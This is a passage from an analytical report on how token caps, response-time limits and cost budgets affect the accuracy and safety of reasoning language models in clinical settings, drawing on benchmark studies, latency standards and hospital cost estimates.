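A model set to reason briefly can lose very little accuracy. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 500 expert-level exam questions from MedXpertQA. It averaged 331 output tokens and 53.4% accuracy at low effort, 924 tokens and 53.0% at high effort, and 42.4% accuracy with reasoning turned off. A few hundred tokens were enough for nearly all the benefit when the model could end its reasoning itself. The evidence on interrupted reasoning also comes from test questions, not live care.

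### What the user receives

When reasoning is cut off, the software around the model determines what the user sees. The worst case is an empty reply, which occurs when hidden reasoning uses up the whole token cap. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of text generation not specific to medicine, 42 of 234 replies were empty with a cap of 1,536 tokens, and between 36% and 50% were empty in an earlier set of runs. The paper attributes this to longer or messier prompts leading to longer reasoning, though it did not test the effect of length separately. Patient records are often long and messy, so a cap that works on short exam questions may fail on them.

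If a model is cut off while writing its visible answer, the reply is incomplete. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed models several microscope images per case and asked for a diagnosis. MedGemma-1.5-4B wrote such long and repetitive explanations that 17.6% of its replies reached the 1,024-token cap. An incomplete reply can still contain something that looks like an answer. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) grades radiation dose calculations with a program that looks for a boxed result and, if it finds none, eventually falls back on the last number in the reply. If the reply was cut off mid-calculation, that number could be an intermediate value, which a hurried clinician could also mistake for the final result.

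Software can instead force an answer from the incomplete reasoning, or discard it and send the question again with a setting that uses less compute. A retry makes the user wait longer and returns a normal-looking reply, with no sign that it came from a different configuration. That reply may also be less accurate. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell by 11 points on MedXpertQA and by 3.6 points on the easier MedQA when it went from low reasoning effort to none.

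### How experiments force an answer

*Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies*, the Yonsei study, prompts the model to put its final answer in a box written in mathematical typesetting code. If the model reaches the limit without answering, the software appends the opening of the box to the text and has the model continue. The most natural continuation is an option letter, which the software grades.

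*MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small medical models for laptops and phones, whose reasoning is cut off with an instruction instead of an opened answer box. The software counts tokens in the thinking channel, the part of the output reserved for reasoning, and at the cap it inserts "Thinking budget exceeded. Please stop thinking and answer now." The model then writes an ordinary answer, which can include an explanation. This leaves room for more reasoning, whereas an opened answer box leaves almost no room.

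Wang and colleagues saved complete runs from seven reasoning models and then cut them at chosen points. For five models, they sent the partial reasoning back in a new request with thinking turned off and asked for an answer letter and a confidence rating. For the other two, they closed the thinking channel at the cut and started the answer line themselves. When the reasoning was cut at 1,500 tokens, average accuracy was 94.1% on MedQA, compared with 95.1% for full runs, and 47.5% on MedXpertQA, compared with 48.9%.

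These averages understate the loss on questions that the cap interrupts, because they include questions that the models finished before the cut. The models finished about 80% of questions on MedQA and 36% on MedXpertQA. Dividing each average loss by the share of interrupted questions gives a loss on those questions of roughly 5 points for MedQA and 2 points for MedXpertQA.

Some of the loss may come from the way the software obtains the answer. Wang and colleagues also gave the last 1,000 or so tokens of each interrupted piece of reasoning to Jev, a model that picks among options without writing any text. When Jev answered the interrupted questions, accuracy on MedXpertQA was 49.9%, slightly above the full runs. Jev has its own medical knowledge, but it also used the partial reasoning. Reading just the first tenth of the reasoning raised its accuracy on MedXpertQA by 8.6 points.

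### The MedPsy experiment

Vitabile and colleagues used 12,549 closed-ended examples from seven medical benchmarks to test caps, with three runs per example. They compared MedPsy-4B with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the general-purpose model from which they built it.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Qwen3: runs reaching cap (%) | Qwen3: accuracy (%) | MedPsy: runs reaching cap (%) | MedPsy: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
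| 300 | 99.0 | 59.45 | 68.0 | 68.07 |
| 600 | 86.2 | 60.07 | 25.1 | 69.51 |
| 900 | 73.3 | 61.04 | 9.6 | 69.96 |
| 1,500 | 53.6 | 62.04 | 1.3 | 70.29 |
| None | 0 | 63.15 | 0 | 70.48 |

With a 300-token cap, Qwen3 lost 3.7 points, while MedPsy lost 2.4 and kept 96.6% of its uncapped score. MedPsy had been trained with a penalty on long responses, so it often finished before reaching the cap. Assuming the cap affected only the runs it interrupted, both models lost about the same on those runs (3.7 points for Qwen3 and 3.5 for MedPsy). MedPsy's smaller overall loss therefore seems to come from being interrupted less often, rather than from answering better after an interruption.

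As the thinking cap tightened, Qwen3's visible answers grew from an average of 451 tokens to 677, and Vitabile and colleagues suggest that the model may have moved some of its reasoning there. MedPsy's answers stayed at around 150 to 160 tokens. With a 300-token thinking cap, Qwen3 wrote about 980 tokens in total. A clinic's time and cost limits apply to all of these tokens, so Qwen3's 59.45% accuracy is for a reply of about 980 tokens, not 300.

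### Why the loss looks small

The 3.7-point loss in the MedPsy experiment is small compared with the 22-point range in MedGemma 27B's scores when software forced it to reason for longer. The MedGemma experiment extended reasoning well past the model's usual length, whereas the MedPsy experiment removed the later part of reasoning that was already long. Later tokens usually add less than early ones. The models and questions also differed, so neither result can be used to predict the other.

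A forced answer can also draw on knowledge that the model can use without reasoning. GPT-6 Luna answered 95.6% of MedQA questions correctly at high effort and 91.4% with reasoning off, so removing all the reasoning lowered its score by only about 4 points. Truncation lowers accuracy more when the answer depends on a long derivation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 1,500-token cut lowered the average accuracy of Wang and colleagues' seven models from 88.3% to 72.9%. Drug-dose calculations may be more like these questions than like most medical exam questions, since the Yonsei team's models did best on calculations with one long chain of steps.

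Forcing an answer at the cap makes the largest difference. If the software had only stopped Qwen3 at 300 thinking tokens, at least 99% of the replies would have been blank, and accuracy would have been at most 1%. At 1,500 tokens it would have been at most 46.4%, compared with the 62.04% that Vitabile and colleagues measured with forced answers. Their results apply only to clinics whose software also asks for an answer at the cap. Other clinics can use a truncation study only if it reports how often the cap took effect and what the software did next.

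### How studies score blank and incomplete replies

Models reach token caps in medical tests even when the caps are generous. Warner and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens, yet MiroThinker 1.5, a 30-billion-parameter model, reached the limit in 13% of evaluations. In *CaseScope*, reasoning models had 4,096 tokens, and 14,623 replies from eight models reached the cap before giving an answer. These included 34.7% of the replies from Qwen3.5-9B, the best open model at choosing among ten diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues told the models to stop thinking and allowed up to 512 more tokens. Only one reply was still unfinished, and they scored it as no answer. MedGemma received no extra tokens to finish its truncated explanations, and the software graded them as they stood.

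Other studies handle missing answers differently. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing examinations, counts every missing or unreadable answer as wrong, including those lost to time-outs, so that a model cannot raise its score by skipping hard questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, excludes unscorable replies. Counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%. Its unscorable replies were malformed rather than truncated, but excluding truncated replies would affect the score in the same way. The benchmark also excluded one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, after 67 of its 284 replies came back empty. Empty replies can result from an exhausted token cap or from other faults.

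*Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes* reports results with invalid outputs counted as wrong and with them left out. It also raises the output cap for reasoning models from 300 to 1,000 tokens to avoid truncation. The higher cap is sensible for measuring a model's knowledge, but the results don't show what would happen in a clinic that kept the lower one.

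Suppose a model finishes 900 of 1,000 questions, gets 765 of them right, and leaves the other 100 blank because it hits the cap. On a second attempt at those 100, it gets 40 right with reasoning off, or 55 with a larger cap.

| Treatment of the 100 blanks | Calculation | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 765 / 1,000 | 76.5% |
| Retry with reasoning off | (765 + 40) / 1,000 | 80.5% |
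| Retry with a larger cap | (765 + 55) / 1,000 | 82.0% |
| Leave out | 765 / 900 | 85.0% |

How evaluators score blank answers changes the model's score by up to 8.5 points and can change which model looks better. Another model that finishes every question and gets 800 right beats this one if blanks count as wrong, but loses to it if evaluators leave them out.

Leaving out blank answers inflates a model's score, especially because blanks tend to fall on hard questions. Wang and colleagues had to rerun Qwen3.8 Flash on 50 of 500 MedXpertQA questions but on only 4 of 500 from the easier MedQA. For nearly all the reruns in their study, the first attempt had used up its 32,000 tokens. They doubled the limit for the second attempt and counted any answers still missing as wrong.

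Retrying failed prompts can greatly increase the share of a test that a model answers. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, a chemistry study, OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered 55.2% of prompts at first and 90.3% after up to two more attempts. The failures were unexplained errors, mostly on question types that needed the most reasoning, and the paper suggests that the model may have run out of room to reason. A clinician seeing a patient may not have time for three attempts.

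If a stopped request leaves an empty box on the clinic's screen, the relevant figure in the example is 76.5%. If the software retries, the relevant figures are the result for that kind of retry and the extra wait. The 85.0% covers only the answers that arrived. *The Copy Ceiling* makes the same distinction and recommends detecting blanks instead of only scoring them as wrong, because the blank rate is a sign of a failing service.

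### What a clinician could lose from the end of an answer

All the truncation experiments above graded a short final answer, such as an option letter. None measured what happens to the rest of a clinical reply, so the risk described here is inferred from the order in which models write.

A cap on length cuts off the end of a reply. Many clinical answers begin with the diagnosis or treatment and end with details such as drug interactions, dose changes for poor kidney function, symptoms that need emergency care, and the date of a follow-up test. Suppose a model recommends trimethoprim for a urinary infection, gives the dose, and then warns against the drug if the patient takes methotrexate, because the combination can damage the bone marrow. If the reply stops after the dose, the clinician sees a plausible prescription that looks complete but lacks the warning. An exam-style grader would still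 mark trimethoprim as correct.

A clinician will notice a blank reply but may not realize that a reply was cut off if it happens to stop at the end of a sentence. Model services commonly return a code when output stops because of length, but the clinician won't see it unless the software displays it. Limiting only the thinking channel could make this kind of loss more likely. Qwen3's visible answers grew by half under the tightest thinking cap, and if a second cap applied to the whole reply, the extra text could push the warnings past it.

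## Response-time limits in clinical work

Hospitals often cap a model's output because staff cannot wait for more. The cap depends on how long they can wait and how fast the hardware generates text. Proposed limits range from half a second for advice shown while a clinician places an order to a minute for a specialist consultation, and overnight work may allow hours. The evidence comes from technical standards, clinicians' own accounts, exam questions and a laboratory simulation, none of which measures how waiting for a language model affects patients.

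### Where the limits come from

Clinicians move through several screens to order a drug in an electronic record, so a delay on one screen recurs many times a day. In *Ten Commandments for Effective Clinical Decision Support*, Bates, Kuperman and colleagues (2003) made speed their first commandment and aimed for less than a second between screens. They based this threshold on users' impressions rather than an experiment.

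Time pressure also affects what clinicians do with advice. In *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (2006), clinicians reported that they were often behind schedule and were then much less likely to accept an alert's suggestion. A slow answer puts a clinician further behind, though the survey did not ask about slow software. One of the ten primary care clinicians interviewed for *Exploring a Need for a Cardiometabolic Disease Staging System* complained of two-minute waits after a single click in the record system.

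*CDS Hooks*, a specification from the health data standards organization HL7, describes how a record system can call an outside decision support service at set moments, such as when a clinician opens a chart or signs an order. The service replies with "cards" of information or suggestions, and the specification recommends that it do so in about 500 milliseconds. *docs / PR #369 Clarify statements around CDS Service perf* (kpshek, 2018) proposed removing an earlier 500-millisecond requirement because services could not meet it in every situation.

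HL7 set a looser but binding limit for insurance coverage checks during ordering, requiring 95% of replies to arrive within 5 seconds. The guide says that a clinician may be unable to continue until the reply arrives, and that the limit may keep insurers from always answering fully. At 35 tokens per second, a speed explained below, a model can generate 175 tokens in 5 seconds and 17 tokens, less than a sentence, in half a second.

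Software may also time out before the clinician stops waiting. In *docs / Issue #14 How should a cds-service let an EHR know*, a discussion of the same standard, one participant argued that hospitals and suppliers should settle time-outs in their contracts. A hospital would then have to check its contract or the software's settings to find its actual limit. A time-out can also be hard to notice because, under *CDS Hooks*, a service with no advice returns an empty list of cards. Unless the record system displays an error, a clinician who sees no card cannot tell whether the service found no problem or timed out.

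Spoken conversation allows the shortest pauses. *Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) found that people in ten languages took about 200 milliseconds on average to begin answering a yes-or-no question. A voice assistant only needs to begin its answer in that time. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or a little over 3 tokens per second, so a model that generates 35 tokens per second easily stays ahead once it starts talking. However, hidden reasoning comes before the first spoken word, and at that rate 300 tokens of it would mean almost 9 seconds of silence.

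The limit for emergency triage is less certain. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula write that triage needs answers in under a second, but they did not measure this. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (2006) suggests that doctors could tolerate longer waits when they choose to consult a system. In that study, doctors and medical students worked through simulated cases with ISABEL, a diagnostic reminder program. They typically spent 6 minutes entering the findings and their own first decisions, then 1 minute reviewing ISABEL's suggestions, which always appeared in under 2 seconds. A 10-second wait would have made the whole task about 2% longer. This may not apply to patients who need treatment immediately, but for them 6 minutes of typing would be a bigger problem than the model's speed.

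Running the model overnight removes most of the time pressure. A model that prepares notes on 200 patients between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. has 144 seconds for each, even if it handles them one at a time. At 35 tokens per second, that is enough for about 5,000 tokens per patient. The notes will miss anything that happens after the model reads the record, such as a blood result that arrives at 7 a.m.

A service can also meet a half-second limit by returning advice it computed earlier, or a card with a link to an application where the clinician waits for a longer answer. *CDS Hooks* permits such links, but busy clinicians may not follow them.

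### From seconds to tokens

The time a user waits has four parts:

total time = queueing + retrieval + reading the prompt + (output tokens ÷ tokens per second)

Queueing is the wait for a free place on the server. Retrieval is the search for documents or parts of the record, for which Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula allow 0.3 seconds. Their version of the formula has no queueing term, so it describes a server with one user. Reading the prompt is fast for a short question but takes longer for a long record. For a reasoning model, generating the output usually takes most of the time.

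Generation speed depends mainly on how fast the processor can read the model's weights from memory, because it has to read all of them to produce each token. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 54 gigabytes. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula put the theoretical maximum for such a model on an A100, a common data-centre processor, at about 35 tokens per second, which means reading nearly 1.9 terabytes every second. They estimate about 3 tokens per second on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

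If generation is the only delay, a limit of 30 seconds allows 1,050 tokens, 10 seconds allows 350 and 4 seconds allows 140. The table shows MedGemma 27B's accuracy at these token budgets on MIRAGE, the set of exam-style questions on which it gained most from forced reasoning. Accuracies between two tested budgets are linearly interpolated. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula counted words rather than tokens, so the last two columns repeat the estimates assuming three quarters of a word per token.

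| Time limit | Tokens | Accuracy if budgets were true tokens (%) | Words | Accuracy by word count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1,050 | 80.1 | 790 | 77.5 |
| 10 seconds | 350 | 68.8 | 260 | 65.4 |
| 4 seconds | 140 | 58.8 | 105 | about 58 |

Cutting the response-time limit from 30 seconds to 10 lowers the model's score by 11 or 12 percentage points, depending on the measure. At 4 seconds, the model scores no higher with reasoning than the 59.9% it scored when it answered directly.

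These figures probably overstate what fits into each limit, because real hardware runs below its theoretical ceiling. At 20 tokens per second, 30 seconds would allow about 450 words and an accuracy near 73%. The calculation also leaves out the time spent on queueing, retrieval and reading the prompt, which matters most when the limit is short, since a 2-second queue uses up half of a 4-second limit.

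The forced-reasoning method is slow because each round needs a new, longer prompt. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that it takes 30.5 seconds with the 512-word budget and 52.5 seconds with the 1,024-word budget. By those estimates, a 30-second limit would give slightly less than 75% accuracy. They may be overestimating the times, though, because they seem to assume that processing a prompt token takes as long as generating a new one, when it is much faster.

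The example also applies only to questions without supporting documents. On PubMedQA, the same model did better with a short budget than with a long one when given the right abstract, so a 4-second limit might not lower accuracy on such questions.

### Several short answers at once

A model can use extra computation without making the user wait much longer if the extra work happens in parallel. Extending one chain of reasoning by 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 more steps, one after another. Five separate answers to the same question don't depend on each other, so the processor can read the weights once and use them to produce the next token of all five.

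In the Yonsei study, two 7B models became much slower as the share of sequential revision grew, while mostly parallel runs stayed fast. Each revision could start only after the previous one finished, and it had a longer text to work from. The Yonsei team therefore recommends parallel answers for emergency departments and sequential reasoning for complex, non-urgent cases.

That advice is hard to apply to urgent drug-dose calculations, because the same two models calculated most accurately with one long chain of steps, the method that takes longest. A conventional dose calculator would be a better choice where one exists, because it returns its result almost instantly.

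The parallel method seems to work very well for exam questions under a tight time limit. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that MedGemma 27B takes 8.6 seconds to produce five answers at once, and the majority vote was 76.9% accurate on MIRAGE. In the example above, a single chain of reasoning reached only 65% to 69% in 10 seconds. Forcing at least 1,024 words of reasoning added about 3 points to the vote's accuracy but took six times as long.

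Voting also gives a rough measure of confidence. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula found that, across all their models on 7,200 four-option questions, the five answers included an average of 2.25 different options when the majority was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. A clinic could show the quick answer when the five answers agree and offer a slower, more thorough run when they don't.

A majority vote among five answers has to wait for the slowest one. If each answer has a 5% chance of taking more than 20 seconds and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one of the five takes that long is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Software can avoid some of this wait by stopping as soon as three answers agree, because the remaining two cannot change the result.

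### The slowest requests

An average response time hides the delays that users are most likely to remember. Tail latency is the latency of the slowest requests, usually given as the 95th or 99th percentile. HL7's limit of 5 seconds for 95% of replies is a limit on tail latency. If a system meets this limit exactly, a clinician who makes 20 requests a day has a 64% chance of waiting more than 5 seconds for at least one reply that day, assuming the delays are independent.

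In *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed three reasoning models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA. They accessed DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high over the internet. They ran the third model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on a laptop chosen to resemble a small clinic's equipment, with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They also ran each model with passages retrieved from 18 medical textbooks.

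| Model | Accuracy (%) | Median time (s) | 95th percentile (s) | Failed first attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 78.2 | 10.1 | 26.8 | 2.3 |
| o3-mini-high with textbooks | 76.5 | 13.3 | 26.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5 | 26.5 | 111.5 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with textbooks | 85.6 | 12.5 | 74.0 | 3.8 |
| Local 8B version | 55.0 | 16.2 | 50.9 | 0.2 |
| Local 8B version with textbooks | 56.8 | 22.6 | 77.5 | 1.3 |

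DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate, but one request in twenty took 111.5 seconds or longer. With textbooks, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high had about the same median response time, but DeepSeek-R1's 95th percentile was almost three times as long. A hospital that compared only medians would miss this difference.

DeepSeek-R1 would probably lose its lead in accuracy under a 30-second limit. At least 95% of o3-mini-high's requests ended within that time, so it would still score about 71% even if every late or failed reply would otherwise have been right. Between half and three quarters of DeepSeek-R1's requests ended within 30 seconds, so it could score at most 75%, and only if it got all of those questions right. Under a 10-second limit, more than three quarters of DeepSeek-R1's replies would be late.

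He and colleagues counted a first attempt as failed if it did not connect, took more than 120 seconds or returned an invalid answer. They then retried the question and used the later answer for the accuracy score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.5% this way, but 4.6% of its first attempts failed, so a clinician who doesn't retry would see accuracy below 89.5%, though no lower than 84.9%.

The local model's 0.2% failure rate shows the advantage of not depending on an internet service, but its answers were right only 55% of the time. It also ran alone on the laptop and handled one question at a time, whereas a shared hospital server would have queues. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high date from early 2025, and newer services run at different speeds. A hospital would need to measure current tail latencies itself, at busy times of day.

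### Scoring answers against a deadline

Multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of its answers that arrive in time accounts for lateness correctly only if late answers are as accurate as punctual ones. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested that assumption outside medicine, on synthetic decisions for automated laboratories.

Barazandeh and colleagues had a model read measurements of an imaginary material sample and decide whether to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1 and rejecting earned nothing, apart from a tiny handling cost. If the answer was late, the system rejected the sample automatically, so an answer could add value only by differing from this fallback. Because the researchers had specified the whole process, they could calculate the exact expected value of every decision.

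One study compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning off and with low-effort reasoning on 1,200 decisions. Every prompt allowed 60 seconds, and the study then applied shorter deadlines to the same answers. At 2.1 seconds, 45% of the low-effort reasoning answers were on time. These were worth an average of 0.051 points each, compared with 0.251 for the late ones. The model had used no reasoning tokens in 96% of the on-time answers, even though the setting allowed them. The deadline therefore excluded the decisions on which reasoning helped, leaving those on which the model hardly needed it.

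Multiplying the on-time share by the average value gives the wrong result here:

predicted value = 0.4525 × 0.1605 = 0.073

delivered value = 0.4525 × 0.0509 = 0.023

The prediction is about three times too high. With t as the share of answers on time, the error is

t × (1 − t) × (average value of late answers − average value of punctual answers)

The prediction's error is zero if all answers are on time, if none are, or if late and on-time answers are worth the same. Part of the error arises because some kinds of decision are both slower and more valuable. When Barazandeh and colleagues compared only similar decisions, the prediction was still twice the delivered value. In a repeat on 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth about three times as much as on-time ones. At 2.1 seconds, fast answers delivered more in the main run but not in the repeat, so the repeat did not confirm which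 setting was better.

In separate runs that generated a new answer for each deadline, answers with reasoning scored only 0.005 points higher than fast answers at 2.1 seconds, but 0.123 higher at 60 seconds. The same comparison on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model whose fast answers were already good, found no clear effect of the deadline. In a test of Haiku without deadlines, going from medium to high effort brought no detectable improvement, while the 99th-percentile latency was 14.2 seconds at high effort and 8.6 at low.

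Stronger models can slow down most on hard cases. In a smaller comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning chose the best action on 88% of the hard decisions, but its median response time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 seconds on hard ones. Sonnet without reasoning delivered the most value at a 2.1-second deadline, while Opus, using a faster service at twice the price per token, delivered the most at deadlines of 4 seconds or longer.

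The reason for the error could well apply in medicine, though the size of these effects will not, since the decisions were artificial and had only two options. When a model's answer comes too late in a clinic, the clinician does whatever they would have done without advice. If the model takes longest on the unusual cases that clinicians also get wrong, a time limit removes a larger share of its benefit than the share of answers that are late.

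The fallback for late answers also matters. When Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the same answers, treating each late one as accepting the sample, the simple prediction understated the advantage of reasoning at some deadlines. Hospital software that carries out a drug order unless a warning arrives in time has this riskier kind of fallback.

An evaluation also has to start timing at the right moment. Barazandeh and colleagues timed some runs from when the measurement became available and others from when the request left their software. Preparing and spacing out requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, so at least 96.5% of answers missed the 2.1-second deadline when timed from the earlier point, whether or not the model reasoned. A supplier that reports only the model's own response time leaves out this delay.

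One possible remedy is to request a fast answer and a reasoned answer together and show the fast one only if the reasoned one is late. In a replay of recorded answers, this did slightly better than always using the best single setting for the deadline, but it cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. A live test was inconclusive.

### Shared servers

A hospital's own server may respond quickly to one user but too slowly when fifty use it at once. Barazandeh and colleagues measured this effect with Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, on a single graphics processor. They sent 8 or 56 requests at once and set a 45-second deadline. The table shows averages for the answers with reasoning.

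| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 2.1 s | 10.0 s |
| Speed of each answer | 35.8 tokens/s | 17.4 tokens/s |
| Output of the whole server | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |
| Total time per answer | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

Almost every answer with reasoning missed the deadline, even though the server's total output tripled, which would look like a success in an efficiency report. Most of the added delay came from slower generation rather than from waiting to start. Fast answers of about seven tokens all met the deadline, even with 56 requests.

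The latency formula explains the result. An answer is on time if its length is no more than its speed multiplied by the time left after the first token. With 8 requests, the limit was about 1,500 tokens (35.8 × 42.9). With 56, it was about 600, and half of the answers needed more than 1,260. The formula is only approximate, since it predicts that 11% of answers would be on time and only 1.4% were. Simultaneous bursts are also harsher than ordinary use, when requests arrive at different times.

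Parallel voting becomes less attractive on a busy server because each answer takes longer to generate. Five answers for one clinician hardly slow each other down, but ten clinicians asking for five answers each create 50 requests. In the Qwen3 experiment, a request ran at 39 tokens per second alone, but at 18 when about 50 ran together. A vote that takes 8 seconds at night might therefore take more than twice as long during a morning ward round.

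### Weighing better answers against delay

A fixed deadline treats an answer at 29 seconds as fully useful and one at 31 seconds as worthless. Clinical delays often do harm more gradually. Eric Horvitz, a physician and computer scientist, developed a theory in the 1980s and 1990s of how a computer should decide when to stop reasoning and act, with urgent medical care as a main application. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, made the value of an action depend on when someone takes it as well as on the patient's condition. In simplified notation, the value of computing for another t seconds is

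expected value of the best action after t more seconds, taken then − expected value of the best action known now, taken now

The system should continue as long as some t makes this positive. If harm grows steadily with time, the formula becomes

net gain = V × (A(t) − A(0)) − c × t

A(t) is the probability of a right answer after t seconds, V is the benefit of a right answer over a wrong one, and c is the harm done by each second of delay. A hard deadline is a special case in which delay does no harm until the limit and then eliminates the whole benefit of answering.

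By Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's estimation method, when MedGemma 27B answers exam questions, a direct answer takes 3.4 seconds and is 59.9% accurate, a vote of five takes 8.6 seconds and is 76.9% accurate, and at least 1,024 words of reasoning takes 52.5 seconds and is 80.1% accurate. Going from the direct answer to the vote gains 17 points in 5.2 extra seconds, or about 1 point for every 0.3 seconds. Going from the vote to the long reasoning gains 3.2 points in 43.9 extra seconds, or about 1 point for every 14 seconds.

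The long reasoning is therefore worthwhile only if one more point of accuracy justifies a wait of at least 14 seconds. That wait is easy to accept for a letter to a specialist but not during a resuscitation, although even then the vote would usually be worth its extra 5 seconds. If the patient is already waiting for a blood result, the model may as well keep reasoning until the result arrives, since this does not delay care.

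The theory is harder to apply than the example suggests because a hospital has to know both the harm from delay and the gain from more reasoning. Few clinicians could say how much harm one second of delay does, and it varies from patient to patient. The gain also varies from case to case, and the software has to predict it before doing the reasoning. Average accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to this gain, because another minute may help a lot when a model is undecided between two diagnoses but does nothing when it has already settled on the right one. Disagreement among parallel answers is one signal that software could use to tell these cases apart, but how well this would work in live care is unknown.

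## Cost limits and the cheaper configurations they lead to

Some clinical work can wait a minute or even overnight for an answer, but the hospital still has to pay for it. A reasoning setting that costs cents per patient can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if the software runs on every note. Hospitals can save money by limiting how much the model reasons, using a smaller model or shortening the prompt. Most evidence on how these changes affect accuracy comes from exam questions, some comes from stored hospital records, and none comes from live care.

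### How the bill arises

A hospital that buys a model as a service pays

annual cost = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose a hospital has GPT-6 Astra check 2,000 notes a day, or 730,000 a year, and each visible answer is 300 tokens long. OpenAI's November 2026 prices are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and output tokens include hidden reasoning. The annual bill then depends on the lengths of the record and the reasoning as follows.

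| Record (tokens) | Reasoning (tokens) | Cost per request | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | $0.09 | $65,700 |
| 5,000 | 6,000 | $0.365 | $266,450 |
| 50,000 | 500 | $0.54 | $394,200 |
| 50,000 | 6,000 | $0.815 | $594,950 |

With the short record, long reasoning quadruples the bill. With the long record it adds only about half, because reading the record already costs 50 cents. A hospital with long records would therefore save more by shortening them than by limiting reasoning. (The table ignores discounts, which suppliers often give for repeated text and for work that can wait overnight.)

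The choice of model affects cost even more. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula list a hosted version of Google's Gemma 27B at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the first row of the table would cost about $480 a year.

They also estimate that one chain of reasoning costs about 3 times as much as a direct answer, and a vote among five chains about 15 times as much. These ratios fit a short exam question. At Gemma's prices they imply a prompt of about 140 tokens, so most of the cost comes from output. With a 5,000-token record in the prompt, one chain would cost only 1.07 times as much as a direct answer, and the vote 5.4 times as much. If the server read the record once and reused it for all five answers, the vote would cost about 1.4 times as much as a direct answer.

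A vote can be cheap even when it costs 15 times as much as a direct answer. At Gemma's prices, 1,000 short questions cost about 2 cents with direct answers and about 27 cents with votes. On MIRAGE, the vote raised MedGemma 27B's accuracy by 17 points, or 170 more right answers per 1,000 questions for about 25 cents more. A hospital using a model of this size has little financial reason to skip the vote on short questions. But with GPT-6 Astra and long records, five answers per patient could be unaffordable.

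A hospital with its own server pays for hardware, electricity and staff instead of paying per request. Warner and colleagues assume $2 an hour for an H100, a data-centre processor, or $17,520 for a year of continuous use. If the hospital also pays one engineer $150,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), it spends about $167,500 a year no matter how much it uses the server. The same money would pay for about 1.9 million GPT-6 Astra requests with short records and short reasoning, or 460,000 with long reasoning.

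Long reasoning therefore makes a local server look better, but the comparison is unfair because a single processor cannot hold a model as capable as Astra. The fair comparison for a local Gemma is a hosted Gemma, which costs a few hundred dollars a year. At this volume, a hospital would run its own model for privacy rather than to save money.

Models with free weights aren't always cheap to run. GLM 4.7, the best downloadable model on *Medmarks*' checkable tasks, cost more per question than the cheapest proprietary models, which wrote far fewer tokens.

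### What hospitals say about running costs

Hospital executives say the cost of AI tools is hard to forecast. Becker's Hospital Review's *‘It could be $10. It could be $10K’* (2026) covers AI tools from Epic, whose electronic record many US hospitals use. The chief information officer of Ochsner, a Louisiana health system, and others told the magazine that the bill depends on usage, the choice of model and how much patients use chatbots. Usage and model choice correspond to terms in the formula above. Patients' chatbot use is harder to control, because a hospital can't easily tell patients to ask fewer questions.

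KLAS Research's *Epic AI* found that most Epic customers accept current prices, but that their confidence depends on costs staying predictable as use grows. A hospital can make its bill more predictable by setting a monthly spending limit, but it then has to decide what happens when it reaches the limit. If the software switches to a cheaper model on the 24th, patients seen after that get a different configuration from those seen earlier in the month.

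Tokens are only part of the cost of clinical AI. In August 2026, Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer said that maintaining clinical AI cost far more than expected (Diaz, 2026, *Mayo AI chief*). Mayo is an unusually heavy user, with more than 500 models in various stages of deployment (Becker's Hospital Review, *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic's more than 500 AI models*). Maintenance can include monitoring, repairs and retesting after updates, and lowering reasoning effort does not reduce those costs.

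HealthLeaders, a trade magazine, calls cost the big barrier and notes that suppliers charge for monitoring as well as for the tools. Small, rural and cash-strapped hospitals must include these charges when deciding whether a tool will pay for itself. If they buy cheaper configurations than the academic hospitals that publish evaluations, the gap between the compute used in those evaluations and the compute they use could be larger.

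Budgets are also tightening in the United States. HR 1, a 2025 law, cuts Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. *HR 1 is changing how health systems buy AI* (Bruce, 2026) reports that executives at five health systems now apply a much higher standard to AI purchases ahead of the 2027 cuts.

### Lower effort

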